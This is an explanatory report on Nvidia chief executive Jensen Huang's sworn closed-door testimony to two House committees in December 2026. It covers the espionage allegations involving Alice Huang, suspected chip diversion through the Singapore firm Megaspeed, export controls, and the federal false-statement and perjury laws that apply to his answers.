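# Jensen Huang's sworn testimony to two House committees, December 2026

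## Why Congress called Huang

On December 1, 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, answered questions under oath and behind closed doors from two committees of the US House of Representatives. One was the Foreign Affairs Committee, which has authority over export controls, the rules on what American companies may sell abroad and to whom. The other was the Select Committee on China, which investigates competition with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Members wanted to know whether restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. They also wanted to know about his relationship with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman whom US intelligence officials suspect of gathering intelligence on him for Beijing. (The two are not related.) Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, the Republicans who chair the committees, released the transcript three days later (House Foreign Affairs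 Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026).

The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s affair* (2026) estimated that Nvidia was worth around $4 trillion in mid-November, and Huang had become an adviser to President Donald Trump on AI. In the three weeks before the interview, Huang had resigned and returned to his job, and Trump had publicly asked him to return. The committees were therefore questioning a man whom the president, from their own party, had just vouched for.

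### Nvidia's chips and the rules on selling them to China

Nvidia, which Huang co-founded in 1993, designs the chips that most AI developers use to train and run their models. A large model needs thousands of these chips working together in a data center. Anyone who controls enough of them can train AI for almost any purpose, including military ones.

*NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China*, a *Newsweek* timeline (Mollman, 2026), explains that the US began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 to limit Beijing's access to computing technology with military and national-security uses. Under these export controls, a company needs a license from the Commerce Department to ship chips above a certain performance level to China, and the department can refuse. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips that complied with the limits, and it kept selling those to Chinese customers.

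Huang has argued for years that the policy could backfire. He says Chinese companies will stay dependent on American technology if they can buy American chips, and will turn to domestic suppliers such as Huawei if they can't. Moolenaar made the opposite case in a December 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He warned against giving China potentially millions of chips that are generations ahead of what it can make itself, and he treated Chinese smuggling as a sign of desperation. The two men are partly addressing different questions. Huang's argument is mostly about who will supply China in the long run, while Moolenaar's is about how much computing power China gets now.

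Trump moved toward Huang's position at the end of 2025. On December 8, he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *Timeline of the stunning fall of powerful Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The permission covered only approved customers. Beijing hesitated for some months before Nvidia confirmed an order and restarted production, Tom's Hardware reported. Trump also considered letting Nvidia sell its newer, more powerful Blackwell chips but backed away from the idea.

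By late 2026, then, Nvidia could legally sell China its weaker chips and, to approved buyers, the H200. It could not sell Blackwell.

But a Chinese company could use a chip without owning it, by renting computing time from a data center in another country. The administration did not restrict this until November 16, 2026, during the events that led to Huang's testimony. The new rules require data centers anywhere in the world to get a US license before they provide large volumes of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Data center operators in five countries, including Singapore, also need a license to ship advanced US chips to clients there, according to the AFP timeline in The New Indian Express' *AI and spies* (2026).

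Diversion, or chip smuggling, is a different matter from renting. It means moving chips to a buyer or country that the export rules bar, often through a third country, so that the paperwork shows a lawful sale to, say, a Malaysian company while the hardware goes somewhere else. The Justice Department announced cases of this kind in November 2025, December 2025 and March 2026, according to the notes to a letter that the Senate Banking Committee posted. The sums are large. Quartz (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on that committee, had listed alleged exports of $160 million in H100 and H200 chips and $510 million in diverted servers, along with graphics processors that went through Malaysia and Thailand. (The H100 is the H200's predecessor.)

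Warren raised these cases in June 2026 when she invited Huang to testify about export law and Nvidia's business in China. Congress had an interest in questioning him months before anyone outside the government had heard the espionage allegation.

### The report of October 29

The New York Times made that allegation public on October 29, the date given by AFP and in the article's web address. The Straits Times gives October 30, probably because it was already the next day in Singapore when the story appeared.

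According to the Times, US intelligence had determined that China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence agency, recruited Alice Huang to collect intelligence on Nvidia's chief executive. US officials believed the agency wanted information about American AI chips and might also have hoped to influence Nvidia to push for greater Chinese access to them. EconoTimes' *House Chairs Ask Nvidia CEO to Brief Them* (2026), citing the Times, reported that a memo with the intelligence behind these claims had circulated among Trump administration policymakers that spring. The Wall Street Journal separately reported that US officials had concluded Alice Huang was passing information to the Chinese government while she worked with Nvidia on data center projects in Asia.

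Alice Huang's job connected the espionage story to the smuggling story. In March 2023 she became managing director of Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company and a large buyer of Nvidia chips. Corporate records cited by the Journal show that she had resigned as a director by November 2023, but the Journal reported that she kept acting as a leader of the company and still introduced herself as its chief executive in August 2025. US investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but the company denies it.

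Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the espionage allegation "entirely baseless vilification and smearing" on November 9, and on November 12 Beijing accused Washington of using spying claims as a pretext for a technological blockade. Nvidia at first described Jensen Huang's contacts with Alice Huang as routine business. It added that regional cloud customers, which include Megaspeed, do not receive sensitive trade secrets or information that bears on national security.

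The case against Alice Huang consists of newspaper accounts of what US officials concluded, and the public cannot check those conclusions because the officials have not published the intelligence. Two news organizations with their own sources reported similar conclusions, which is some evidence that officials hold them but much weaker evidence that the officials are right. Mollman notes that no public evidence has established that Jensen Huang knowingly acted for Chinese interests or knew of her alleged intelligence role. The sequence of events also does not establish that she changed his views on exports, which he was already pressing for commercial reasons any chipmaker would share.

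The reports were awkward for the White House too. The Times reported that US agencies had Alice Huang under electronic surveillance and came across her communications with an American whom they later identified as Jensen Huang. They did not then give him a defensive briefing, a warning officials can offer someone whom a foreign intelligence service may be targeting, but they did tell the president. A US official and other sources told ABC News that Trump first heard about the relationship in the fall of 2025 and took no action. Secretary of State Marco Rubio raised it with Trump again on May 12, 2026, aboard Air Force One, shortly before Jensen Huang joined the president on a state visit to China.

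Between those two briefings, Trump made his decision on the H200 and, in March 2026, appointed Huang to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. None of this shows that the relationship affected policy, but it means that any inquiry into what Huang knew would also raise the question of what the administration knew when it loosened the rules.

### The request for testimony

The first letter from Congress went out on November 4, six days after the Times report. The Select Committee on the CCP made it public the next day in *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026). Moolenaar and Mast signed it with Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee. They asked Huang for a joint closed-door briefing on November 18 and gave him until November 11 to accept or offer another date.

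Their stated grounds were almost entirely about espionage. They asked about his interactions with Alice Huang, whom they called a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset, and about Nvidia's defenses against foreign spying. Chinese access to advanced US technology, they wrote, was at the core of the investigations their three committees were already running. EconoTimes pointed out that the chairmen neither said which reports they were relying on nor disclosed any intelligence, and that they did not accuse Huang or Nvidia of knowingly sharing information with Beijing. At this stage Congress was mostly acting on what it had read in the newspapers. (Crawford's committee can see classified material, so the chairmen may have known more than they put in writing.)

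The November 18 briefing did not happen as planned. On November 12, the day after the deadline and the day Huang resigned, the chairmen wrote to him again. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026) describes the letter as a request to appear before Congress. This time the chairmen also wrote to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and to Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary whose bureau administers the export controls.

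They gave no separate reason in their public statement for wanting those two men, but recent reporting suggests a likely one. The Times reported that Teter contacted Commerce Department investigators in August 2025 about their Megaspeed case and told them that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to do so. This worried some of the investigators, who had not yet ruled out Nvidia as a subject. Kessler later told officials to follow the rules strictly in handling the case, and did not order them to give Nvidia information.

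On November 17, the chairmen announced in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026) that Huang would appear on December 1 and Teter on December 2. Both came voluntarily, without a subpoena. The format had changed from a briefing to a transcribed interview, a closed session in which members and congressional staff question a witness and a reporter records every word.

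By then, the chairmen also wanted answers on Nvidia's role in letting "dangerous PRC actors" get its most advanced chips, which the public summary of their first letter had not mentioned. They were slightly more careful about Alice Huang, now calling her a "potential" Chinese intelligence asset. The Intelligence Committee was still part of the plan on November 17, but only Mast and Moolenaar put their names to the announcement when the transcript came out in December.

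On the evening of the interview, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority complained in *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) that Huang had had 27 days to prepare and still could not recall basic facts about his business. That counts from the first letter, on November 4, to December 1. Huang had known for that long that Congress wanted to question him about Alice Huang and Nvidia's security, but he had less time to prepare for this interview, because the committees announced its date and format only two weeks beforehand. For 11 of the 27 days he also had no position at Nvidia, and presumably less access to its staff and records. I would not give this much weight, since he had been back in charge for eight days by the time he testified.

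### Resignation and return

Nvidia's board changed its position on Huang several times in November. On Sunday, November 8, Huang told employees in an email that he had been unfaithful to his wife, but he did not name anyone. The same day, Nvidia announced that a committee of independent directors would oversee an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The directors said they had no reason to believe that anyone had compromised national security or company secrets, and expressed confidence in Huang. The Times reported that he had acknowledged to the board an intimate relationship with the executive whom US intelligence officials had linked to Beijing. Nvidia's shares fell as much as 8% the next day, taking about $300 billion off the company's value.

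Four days later, on November 12, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became the board's first chair.

Nvidia gave no reason for Huang's departure. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, attributed it to mounting pressure over his extramarital affairs. *Wired*'s anonymous sources said the main cause was the board's growing frustration with his lack of candor, according to *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for “Accounting Issues”* (Tangermann, 2026). Their version would matter more to Congress than the affairs, because it concerns whether Huang tells the truth when people with authority over him ask questions. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026),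 Moolenaar called the departure a "firing" and urged Nvidia to appoint leaders who would put national security first.

The campaign to bring him back started almost at once. By November 15, more than 158,000 people, including Elon Musk, had signed an open letter calling for his reinstatement. Trump, who had first suggested former Apple chief Tim Cook as a successor, said he was open to the idea. But the directors ruled out his return when Nvidia reported its quarterly results on November 17, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*.

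The share price then fell further, dropping more than 11% on Friday, November 20. Tangermann put the loss over the previous month at 40%. The whole market was falling that week, so the scandal can't account for all of the decline. On November 21, Dina (2026) reported in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* that Trump had said he would like to see Huang "make a big apology and go back". On Sunday, Trump posted that reinstating Huang would be best for the company and the country.

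The board's vote to reinstate Huang was unanimous, and Nvidia announced it on Monday, November 23. According to Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president, CEO and board director* (2026), the directors said that their discussions with Huang had satisfied them of his candor and his ability to lead. They also said that input from senior levels of the US government had made them confident that his return posed no national security risk, but they did not name the officials. Trump seems to have known beforehand, since shortly before the announcement he told a PBS reporter that Huang was "back where he should be."

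Trump went further in a statement afterwards, saying the attorney general had confirmed that officials had no evidence of Huang breaking the law (quoted in Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). CNA's *Jensen Huang's stunning return as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reported that Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% in a day.

The board's reasons are weaker than they first appear, because its own investigation had not finished and the directors were relying on conversations with Huang and on assurances from an administration whose president wanted him back. The assurances may still be true, since the government holds the intelligence on Alice Huang and is better placed than any board to judge the risk. But outsiders can't tell how much the officials reviewed, and the attorney general's reported view concerns Huang personally, which leaves open whether Megaspeed or anyone else broke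 the export rules. Around this time, Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

His return also added to the scrutiny from Congress, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed*. The December 1 date did not change, and he would now testify as Nvidia's sitting chief executive.

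### The other investigations

The House committees were working alongside several other bodies, each with a different question and different powers.

- The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed over suspected diversion. The Commerce Department opened the original case in late 2024. After Teter's approach to its investigators in 2025, Commerce officials told their partner agencies about the contact, and the Justice Department asked Commerce to pause its work, according to the Times.
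- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what public companies tell investors, is investigating Nvidia. Almazora (2026), in *Embattled Nvidia faces SEC probe as California attorney general mulls action*, reported on November 17 that regulators were focusing on its disclosures. Later reports said the agency was also examining its accounting. That inquiry is at an early stage, according to The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026), and nobody has said publicly which accounting practices are at issue.
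- Nvidia's independent directors are running the company's internal investigation. On November 10 Nvidia said they had hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. The board described the subject as the reported foreign intelligence effort. Trump described an internal investigation into export-control compliance, and it is unclear whether he meant the same one.
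- Authorities in Malaysia are looking into whether Speedmatrix, a subsidiary of Megaspeed, diverted advanced AI chips abroad, according to the AFP timeline in The New Indian Express. Megaspeed says it is checking its own compliance with export controls and will work with the US government.

The Commerce Department also faces questions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that several departments had "for months" supported putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, and blamed Commerce for failing to do it. AFP reported that Lutnick would also testify, about allegations that his department had not acted on its suspicions.

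When Huang went into the interview, federal investigators were looking at one of his customers and securities regulators were looking at his company. Both could read whatever he said under oath. A careful lawyer would have told him to say only what he was sure of. That is one reason, though there may be others, why a witness in his position might often answer that he did not remember.

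## How the closed-door interview worked

Huang walked through a crowd of reporters to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's hearing room without answering their shouted questions. He testified before only four people, the chairmen, Mast and Moolenaar, and the ranking member (senior Democrat) of each committee, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The ranking members are Gregory Meeks on Foreign Affairs and Ro Khanna on the Select Committee. The House Intelligence Committee had dropped out by that morning, according to Associated Press' *The Latest* (2026).

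Congressional staff led the questioning and members interjected with their own questions, according to House aides cited in The Straits Times' *US lawmakers say Nvidia’s Huang was evasive after denying sharing secrets* (2026), a Reuters story. Staff can spend an hour on one subject and return to unsatisfactory answers, which is hard for a member with five minutes at a televised hearing. The session lasted through House votes on an infrastructure permitting bill and a break for pizza.

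Moolenaar counted eight lawyers in the room. Some may have been there to represent Nvidia, which, like Huang, had something to lose and could try to protect itself by blaming him.

Reporters had a copy of Huang's prepared statement before the questions began. In it he apologized for his affairs, recalled coming to the United States at nine and washing dishes at Denny's, and defended Nvidia's record on exports. He limited several claims to what he knew or believed. *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026) quotes his assurance that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China, "to the best of my knowledge." He also said he *believed* Nvidia had followed export law and did not *believe* he had given Alice Huang confidential information. Proving such a statement false requires proving what Huang thought when he wrote it, which is harder than proving where a chip went.

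### Eleven hours or twelve

Most reports put the interview at 12 hours or just under, while some say nearly 11. The longer figure seems to include breaks. Huang had arrived by 9:40 a.m., and Associated Press' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated* (2026) reported that he had left by 9:53 p.m. Those 12 hours or so included time for pizza, and Reuters called the questioning "intermittent." If the breaks totaled about an hour, the time on the record would be close to 11 hours. This is an inference from the arrival and departure times, since the news reports don't explain how they counted.

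### The transcript

The Select Committee expected to publish the transcript midweek, Curi reported, but it came out on the evening of Friday, December 4. Huang had testified publicly to the Senate Banking Committee the day before, so nobody watching that hearing at home could compare his answers with what he had told the House.

For three days the public had only the members' accounts. Mast and Moolenaar spoke to reporters as soon as the session ended, and Khanna went on CNN. NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026) reported that much of the transcript was already familiar when it appeared. But the members' accounts did not always match. A senior House Republican said Huang had "recanted" his position that there had been little or no chip smuggling into China. Meeks said Huang knew advanced AI chips had reached China but had not said they were Nvidia's. These are different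 admissions, and readers need Huang's exact words to tell which one he made.

The transcript is 253 pages long. The chairmen called it complete, but *What Jensen Huang Told Congress Behind Closed Doors* (Bower, 2026) links to a copy whose title marks it as redacted. Committees often black out staff names, which may be why NPR could not identify the person who asked whether Huang had a memory disorder.

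### Why an interview and not a deposition or a hearing

A committee can get testimony from a private citizen in three main ways: a hearing, a deposition or a transcribed interview. House rules cover the first two in detail but include very little about transcribed interviews, so the committee and the witness set most of the terms by agreement.

| | Transcribed interview | Deposition under subpoena | Public hearing |
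|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | The witness agrees to come | The committee compels it | By invitation or subpoena |
| Oath | Unusual | Required | Up to the committee |
| Who asks | Mostly staff, in long rounds | Committee lawyers or members, in long rounds | Members, usually five minutes each |
| Refusing a question | The witness can decline any question, and the committee can answer with a subpoena | Only to protect a legal privilege, and the chair rules on the objection | The chair can press for an answer, and a subpoena gives that force |
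| What the public sees | Nothing official until the committee releases a transcript | The same, but the ranking member can object to a release and send the matter to the full committee | Everything, usually live |

Huang agreed to appear after Republicans had threatened to subpoena him, according to CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify* (2026). The Select Committee on the CCP described his agreement as voluntary, and legally it was.

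This arrangement usually benefits both sides. The committee gets a long session without first fighting over a subpoena, which can take months and end in a contempt vote. The witness avoids the cameras and can negotiate the subjects and who sits beside him. The choice of who sat beside him probably mattered here, because House deposition regulations admit the witness's own lawyers but bar lawyers for anyone else. A lawyer who represented only Nvidia would have had to wait outside a deposition.

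Huang also kept the right to refuse a question or leave. The Associated Press wrote that he repeatedly "declined to answer questions, saying he didn't know or didn't recall," which conflates two responses that the law treats differently. A witness who refuses to answer can't have lied by doing so, though he risks a subpoena, whereas saying he doesn't recall is testimony about his own memory and can be false.

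### What the oath added

Huang was under oath, which is unusual for a transcribed interview. House staff commonly begin these interviews by telling the witness that he is not under oath but must still, by law, answer truthfully.

They mean section 1001 of Title 18, the federal criminal code. The section makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to any branch of the federal government. A statement is material if it could have influenced the body that heard it. In Congress, the section covers any investigation that a committee conducts under its chamber's rules, which clearly includes an inquiry into chip exports by the committee in charge of export controls. It does not require an oath. It also covers written statements, so it applied to both the document Huang brought and what he said in the room.

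Perjury, under section 1621, carries the same maximum sentence as a false statement under section 1001 but is harder to prove. The witness must have sworn to tell the truth before a "competent tribunal, officer, or person," in a setting where federal law authorizes an oath, and must then have willfully stated something material that he did not believe. Courts also require a second witness or some corroboration, under an old rule of evidence that does not apply to section 1001.

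An oath in this setting was probably valid. A separate statute, section 191 of Title 2, lets committee chairmen administer oaths to witnesses they are examining, and lets any member do so in a matter before a committee of his own chamber. Two chairmen took part in this interview, and if either of them swore Huang in, the oath had a clear basis in law.

A defense lawyer could still argue that too few members were present. In *Christoffel v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court threw out a union official's conviction for lying to a House committee because the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that a quorum was present when he testified. House rules now let committees take testimony with as few as two members present. It is unclear whether that requirement applies to an interview. If it does, fewer than two members might have been present for a disputed answer, since staff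 led the session while members left to vote.

This dispute may never matter much, because section 1001 carries an equally heavy penalty for the same lie and requires prosecutors to prove less. The oath could still help them slightly, because the Justice Department has accepted since 2014 that a "willful" false statement is one the speaker knew was unlawful. A witness who has just sworn to tell the truth will struggle to claim he didn't know that lying was illegal.

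The third statute, section 1505, makes it a crime to "corruptly" obstruct a congressional inquiry, or to try to, again with up to five years in prison in a case like this. Congress defined "corruptly" in 1996, after an appeals court found the word too vague to support the conviction of John Poindexter, President Reagan's national security adviser, for misleading Congress about the Iran-Contra affair. The definition requires an improper purpose, and its examples include making a false *or misleading* statement and destroying documents. This could bear on Huang's testimony, reported by NPR, that he routinely deleted his messages. The habit itself is not obstruction, but it would be obstruction to delete any messages to keep them from the committees.

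In 2019 a jury convicted Roger Stone, a longtime Trump associate, under sections 1001 and 1505 for what he had told the House Intelligence Committee two years earlier. He too had testified voluntarily and behind closed doors.

### Evasive answers

Perjury law leaves witnesses a good deal of room to avoid a question without lying. The leading case is *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston was a film producer whose company had gone bankrupt. A creditor's lawyer asked him under oath whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. The lawyer then asked if he ever had. Bronston replied that the company had held an account in Zurich for about six months. Both answers were true, but Bronston had also had a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years, and his reply steered the lawyer away from it.

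The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Bronston's perjury conviction. The justices reasoned that Section 1621 punishes a witness who *states* what he does not believe, and Bronston had only implied it. They assumed that he might well have meant to mislead, but they put the burden on the questioner to notice that the reply didn't fit the question and ask again.

The format matters because a questioner with hours available can follow up on an evasive answer, which the questioner in *Bronston* did not do. NPR's account has at least one example, in which Huang gave a brief denial about Alice Huang's access to his devices and a more informative answer when someone returned to the subject later. Under *Bronston*, the committees are partly responsible for any evasive answer in the transcript that they did not follow up.

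*Bronston* interprets the perjury statute. Courts have generally applied its reasoning to false statements under section 1001 as well, but that section also forbids concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device." Courts usually look for a legal duty to disclose the fact before they apply this clause, and a voluntary witness rarely has one. The obstruction statute fits a misleading but true answer better, since its definition uses the word "misleading." But prosecutors would have to prove the improper purpose, and a witness with several lawyers beside him can say he answered narrowly on their advice.

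### "I do not recall"

*Bronston* does not protect a witness who falsely says he has forgotten something. Prosecutors can charge a lie about memory like any other lie. The chairmen counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" in the transcript, and each is lawful if true.

Prosecutors have won convictions on such charges. Michael Cohen, Trump's former lawyer, pleaded guilty in 2018 to making false statements in a letter to two congressional committees about a plan for a Trump tower in Moscow. One was that he did not recall any response from the Russian government, though prosecutors said he remembered speaking for about 20 minutes with someone in the Kremlin press office. Lewis Libby, Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff, went to trial in 2007 on charges of lying to the FBI and a grand jury, and blamed a faulty memory. The jury heard several witnesses describe conversations that Libby said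 he had forgotten, and convicted him on four of five counts.

In both cases, the evidence of what the witness remembered came from sources other than the witness. Prosecutors need a record of the event and, preferably, evidence that the witness was thinking about it around the time he denied remembering it. A busy executive can plausibly forget a meeting from 2023, but he would have more trouble explaining a message about it sent the week before he testified.

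Huang's deleted messages would make a case like that harder to build. But the reported US surveillance of Alice Huang picked up her communications with him, so the government may have its own record of some of the conversations he said he could not recall. Intelligence agencies are often reluctant to let such material be used in court, though.

Mast told reporters that if Huang had answered truthfully, he had shown "willful blindness" to national security. In criminal law, willful blindness means that the defendant believed a fact was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Courts can treat this as knowledge, so it could count against someone accused of knowingly breaking the export rules. It gives much less support to a charge of lying to Congress, because a person who deliberately avoided finding out can truthfully answer "I don't know."

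Congress can't bring any of these charges. It can refer a witness to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. The department answers to President Trump, who had just helped Huang get his job back. But prosecutors have five years to charge a false statement, so they have until December 2031, almost three years after Trump's term ends, unless he pardons Huang first.

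## What he said about Megaspeed and smuggled chips

Huang's answers about Megaspeed are easier to check than most of his testimony. The US and Singapore have each been investigating the company for well over a year, and in November 2026 both governments published short accounts of their work. The accounts establish when Nvidia had reason to worry about Megaspeed as a customer, but not whether Megaspeed smuggled chips.

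### Megaspeed's origins and purchases

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, a spinoff of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. It was renamed in March 2023, the month Alice Huang became managing director. AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters story based on business filings, reported that Megaspeed is now wholly owned by Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded in October 2023. The same two Singaporeans are the only listed officers of both firms. One of them became a director of Swiftdata on October 31, 2023, and of Megaspeed less than two weeks later, about when Alice Huang stopped being managing director after eight months. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reported that US investigators have been examining Megaspeed's ownership as well as its chips.

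The company's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from nothing to $294 million. It lost $20 million in 2024. The cash flow statement that Reuters saw listed only about $845,000 for investing activities that year, which is hard to reconcile with $3 billion of assets. A supplier, lender or leasing company may have financed most of the hardware. Or the filing may have given the figure in thousands, but even $845 million would leave most of the growth unexplained.

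On its website, Megaspeed calls itself an Nvidia Cloud Partner, a company that rents out computing power on Nvidia hardware with Nvidia's endorsement. It offers two kinds of system: H100 servers, usually with eight chips each, and the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China at all.

The only total for Megaspeed's purchases comes from Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), which cites earlier reporting that the company bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. US officials have not said how many chips that was. At a roughly guessed price of $30,000 to $40,000 for a top Nvidia chip as part of a finished server, the money would have bought between 120,000 and 160,000 of them. That would be enough for several very large training clusters, so it matters a good deal whether the chips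 are still where Megaspeed said they would be.

### What investigators have made public

On November 17, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department took the unusual step of describing an open investigation in a joint statement. Commerce opened the case after spotting suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.

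That same month, US agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed for an end-use check, to see whether controlled goods were where the buyer had said they would be. They also interviewed Alice Huang, whom the two departments describe as its chief executive at the time, although company filings listed her as having left about a year and a half earlier. Megaspeed now says she left in August 2025. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

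The departments did not say what the agents found on that visit. Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly criticized Commerce's handling of Megaspeed four days earlier, which gave the departments a reason to appear to be pursuing the case energetically, but they referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred."

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its police are investigating a different offence. They can't charge anyone merely for sending an American chip to China, but they can charge people who lie when they buy one. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) dates the case to February 2025, three months before Commerce asked Nvidia for records, and says no foreign government requested it. The police and customs service suspected that Megaspeed and several other companies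 had made false declarations when they bought servers. Evertiq adds that the servers went through Singapore to Malaysia, and that the police were trying to find out whether someone had then sent them elsewhere.

In February 2026, the Singapore police decided they did not have enough evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offense in those purchases. But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, and they warned her and barred her from returning to the country. Koh (2026) reports in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* that the police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people. Koh also reports that Singapore asked in 2025 for information about Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips, and has received little. Investigators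 would naturally check a server maker's order records for what a buyer declared, so the missing information may be part of why the case has moved slowly.

The strongest action so far came on November 23, hours after Nvidia reinstated Huang, when the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, its owner Swiftdata and five other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Anyone who wants to send them goods covered by US export rules now needs a license, which officials will deny by default, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, as *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) reported.

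A blacklisting does not prove that a company diverted chips. Under the export regulations, officials can list a company because it has been involved in activity that harms national security, or because it poses a significant risk of becoming involved. For Megaspeed and the others, Commerce cited the risk of "being or becoming involved" in diversion and did not state that any of them had diverted a chip. Officials may have chosen the milder ground because they lack proof, or because they did not want to reveal evidence in an open criminal case.

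Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that Commerce had left out of the listing a footnote it often uses to extend such bans to goods made abroad with American technology. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, so without the footnote the listing might not stop a sale. Commerce officials replied that existing rules already cover AI chips wherever they are made.

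Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, said on November 12 that it had hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its graphics processors (Cheong, 2026, *Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to review export control compliance*). A thorough inventory, with serial numbers checked against purchase records, would be the best possible evidence on whether chips were smuggled. Finding nearly all of them in Megaspeed's own data centers would seriously weaken the smuggling theory. But Megaspeed is paying for the inventory and has not published a result.

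Neither government has publicly traced a particular Megaspeed chip to a buyer in China.

### How chips leave the supply chain

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture them. It sells most of them to server makers such as Supermicro, which build them into machines and sell those to data center operators, sometimes through a distributor. An operator may use the machines itself or run a cloud service that rents them by the hour to clients in other countries. A chip can easily change hands three times before anyone trains a model on it, and Nvidia may be a party to only the first sale.

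In a typical diversion, a company in a permitted country orders servers and falsely declares that it will use them in its own data center there. The server maker ships them, and if everyone else believes the declaration, only the buyer has knowingly broken the export rules so far. The buyer then sends the servers to a second company, perhaps in another country and with a different description on the customs form, and the second company ships them to China. By then Nvidia and the server maker have been paid, and an investigator has to reconstruct the route from the paperwork of several firms in several jurisdictions.

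Chip smuggling happens on a large scale. The Justice Department counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration into alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. At eight chips per server, that would be more than 7,000 chips.

Nvidia can intervene at three points. Before a sale, it can investigate the customer and refuse to supply it, as it did with Megaspeed in June 2025. It depends here on what the customer and the server maker disclose, and a front company exists to pass exactly this kind of check. After the servers arrive, Nvidia can visit the data center and look for them. A visit shows what was in the building that day. The operator can move the machines a month later, and an inspector who counts cabinets without reading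 serial numbers could miss a substitution. (The sponsors of the chip-tracking bills in Congress want to close this gap.)

The third point is support, which Huang has emphasized. The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) covers Nvidia's stockholder meeting that June, where he said smugglers can't get repairs or help from the company and that a data center built on diverted chips will fail. He has a point, since large clusters break down constantly and their owners rely on the manufacturer for parts and software fixes. But if the problem were as severe as Huang suggested, buyers would presumably have stopped paying smugglers, and the Justice Department's cases suggest they have not. Smaller clusters need less help, and a buyer with no legal source of Blackwell chips may tolerate a lot of failures.

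In the House interview, Huang stressed how many companies handle the product after Nvidia. NPR reported that he said Nvidia follows the export rules and requires its customers to do the same, but that there are "too many points of leakages" between the chip and the data center. This is a fair description of the supply chain but a less persuasive account of who is responsible. Nvidia has more leverage than any other company in the chain, because it decides which customers get chips that are in high demand and its partners depend on staying in its favor.

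Chinese companies can rent computing power from chips that stay outside China, and until the rules of November 16 this was generally legal. A statement that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China" could therefore be true even if Chinese companies had been using its chips all along. Working out how much computing power China got through Megaspeed requires information about its clients as well as its hardware.

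### His answers about Megaspeed

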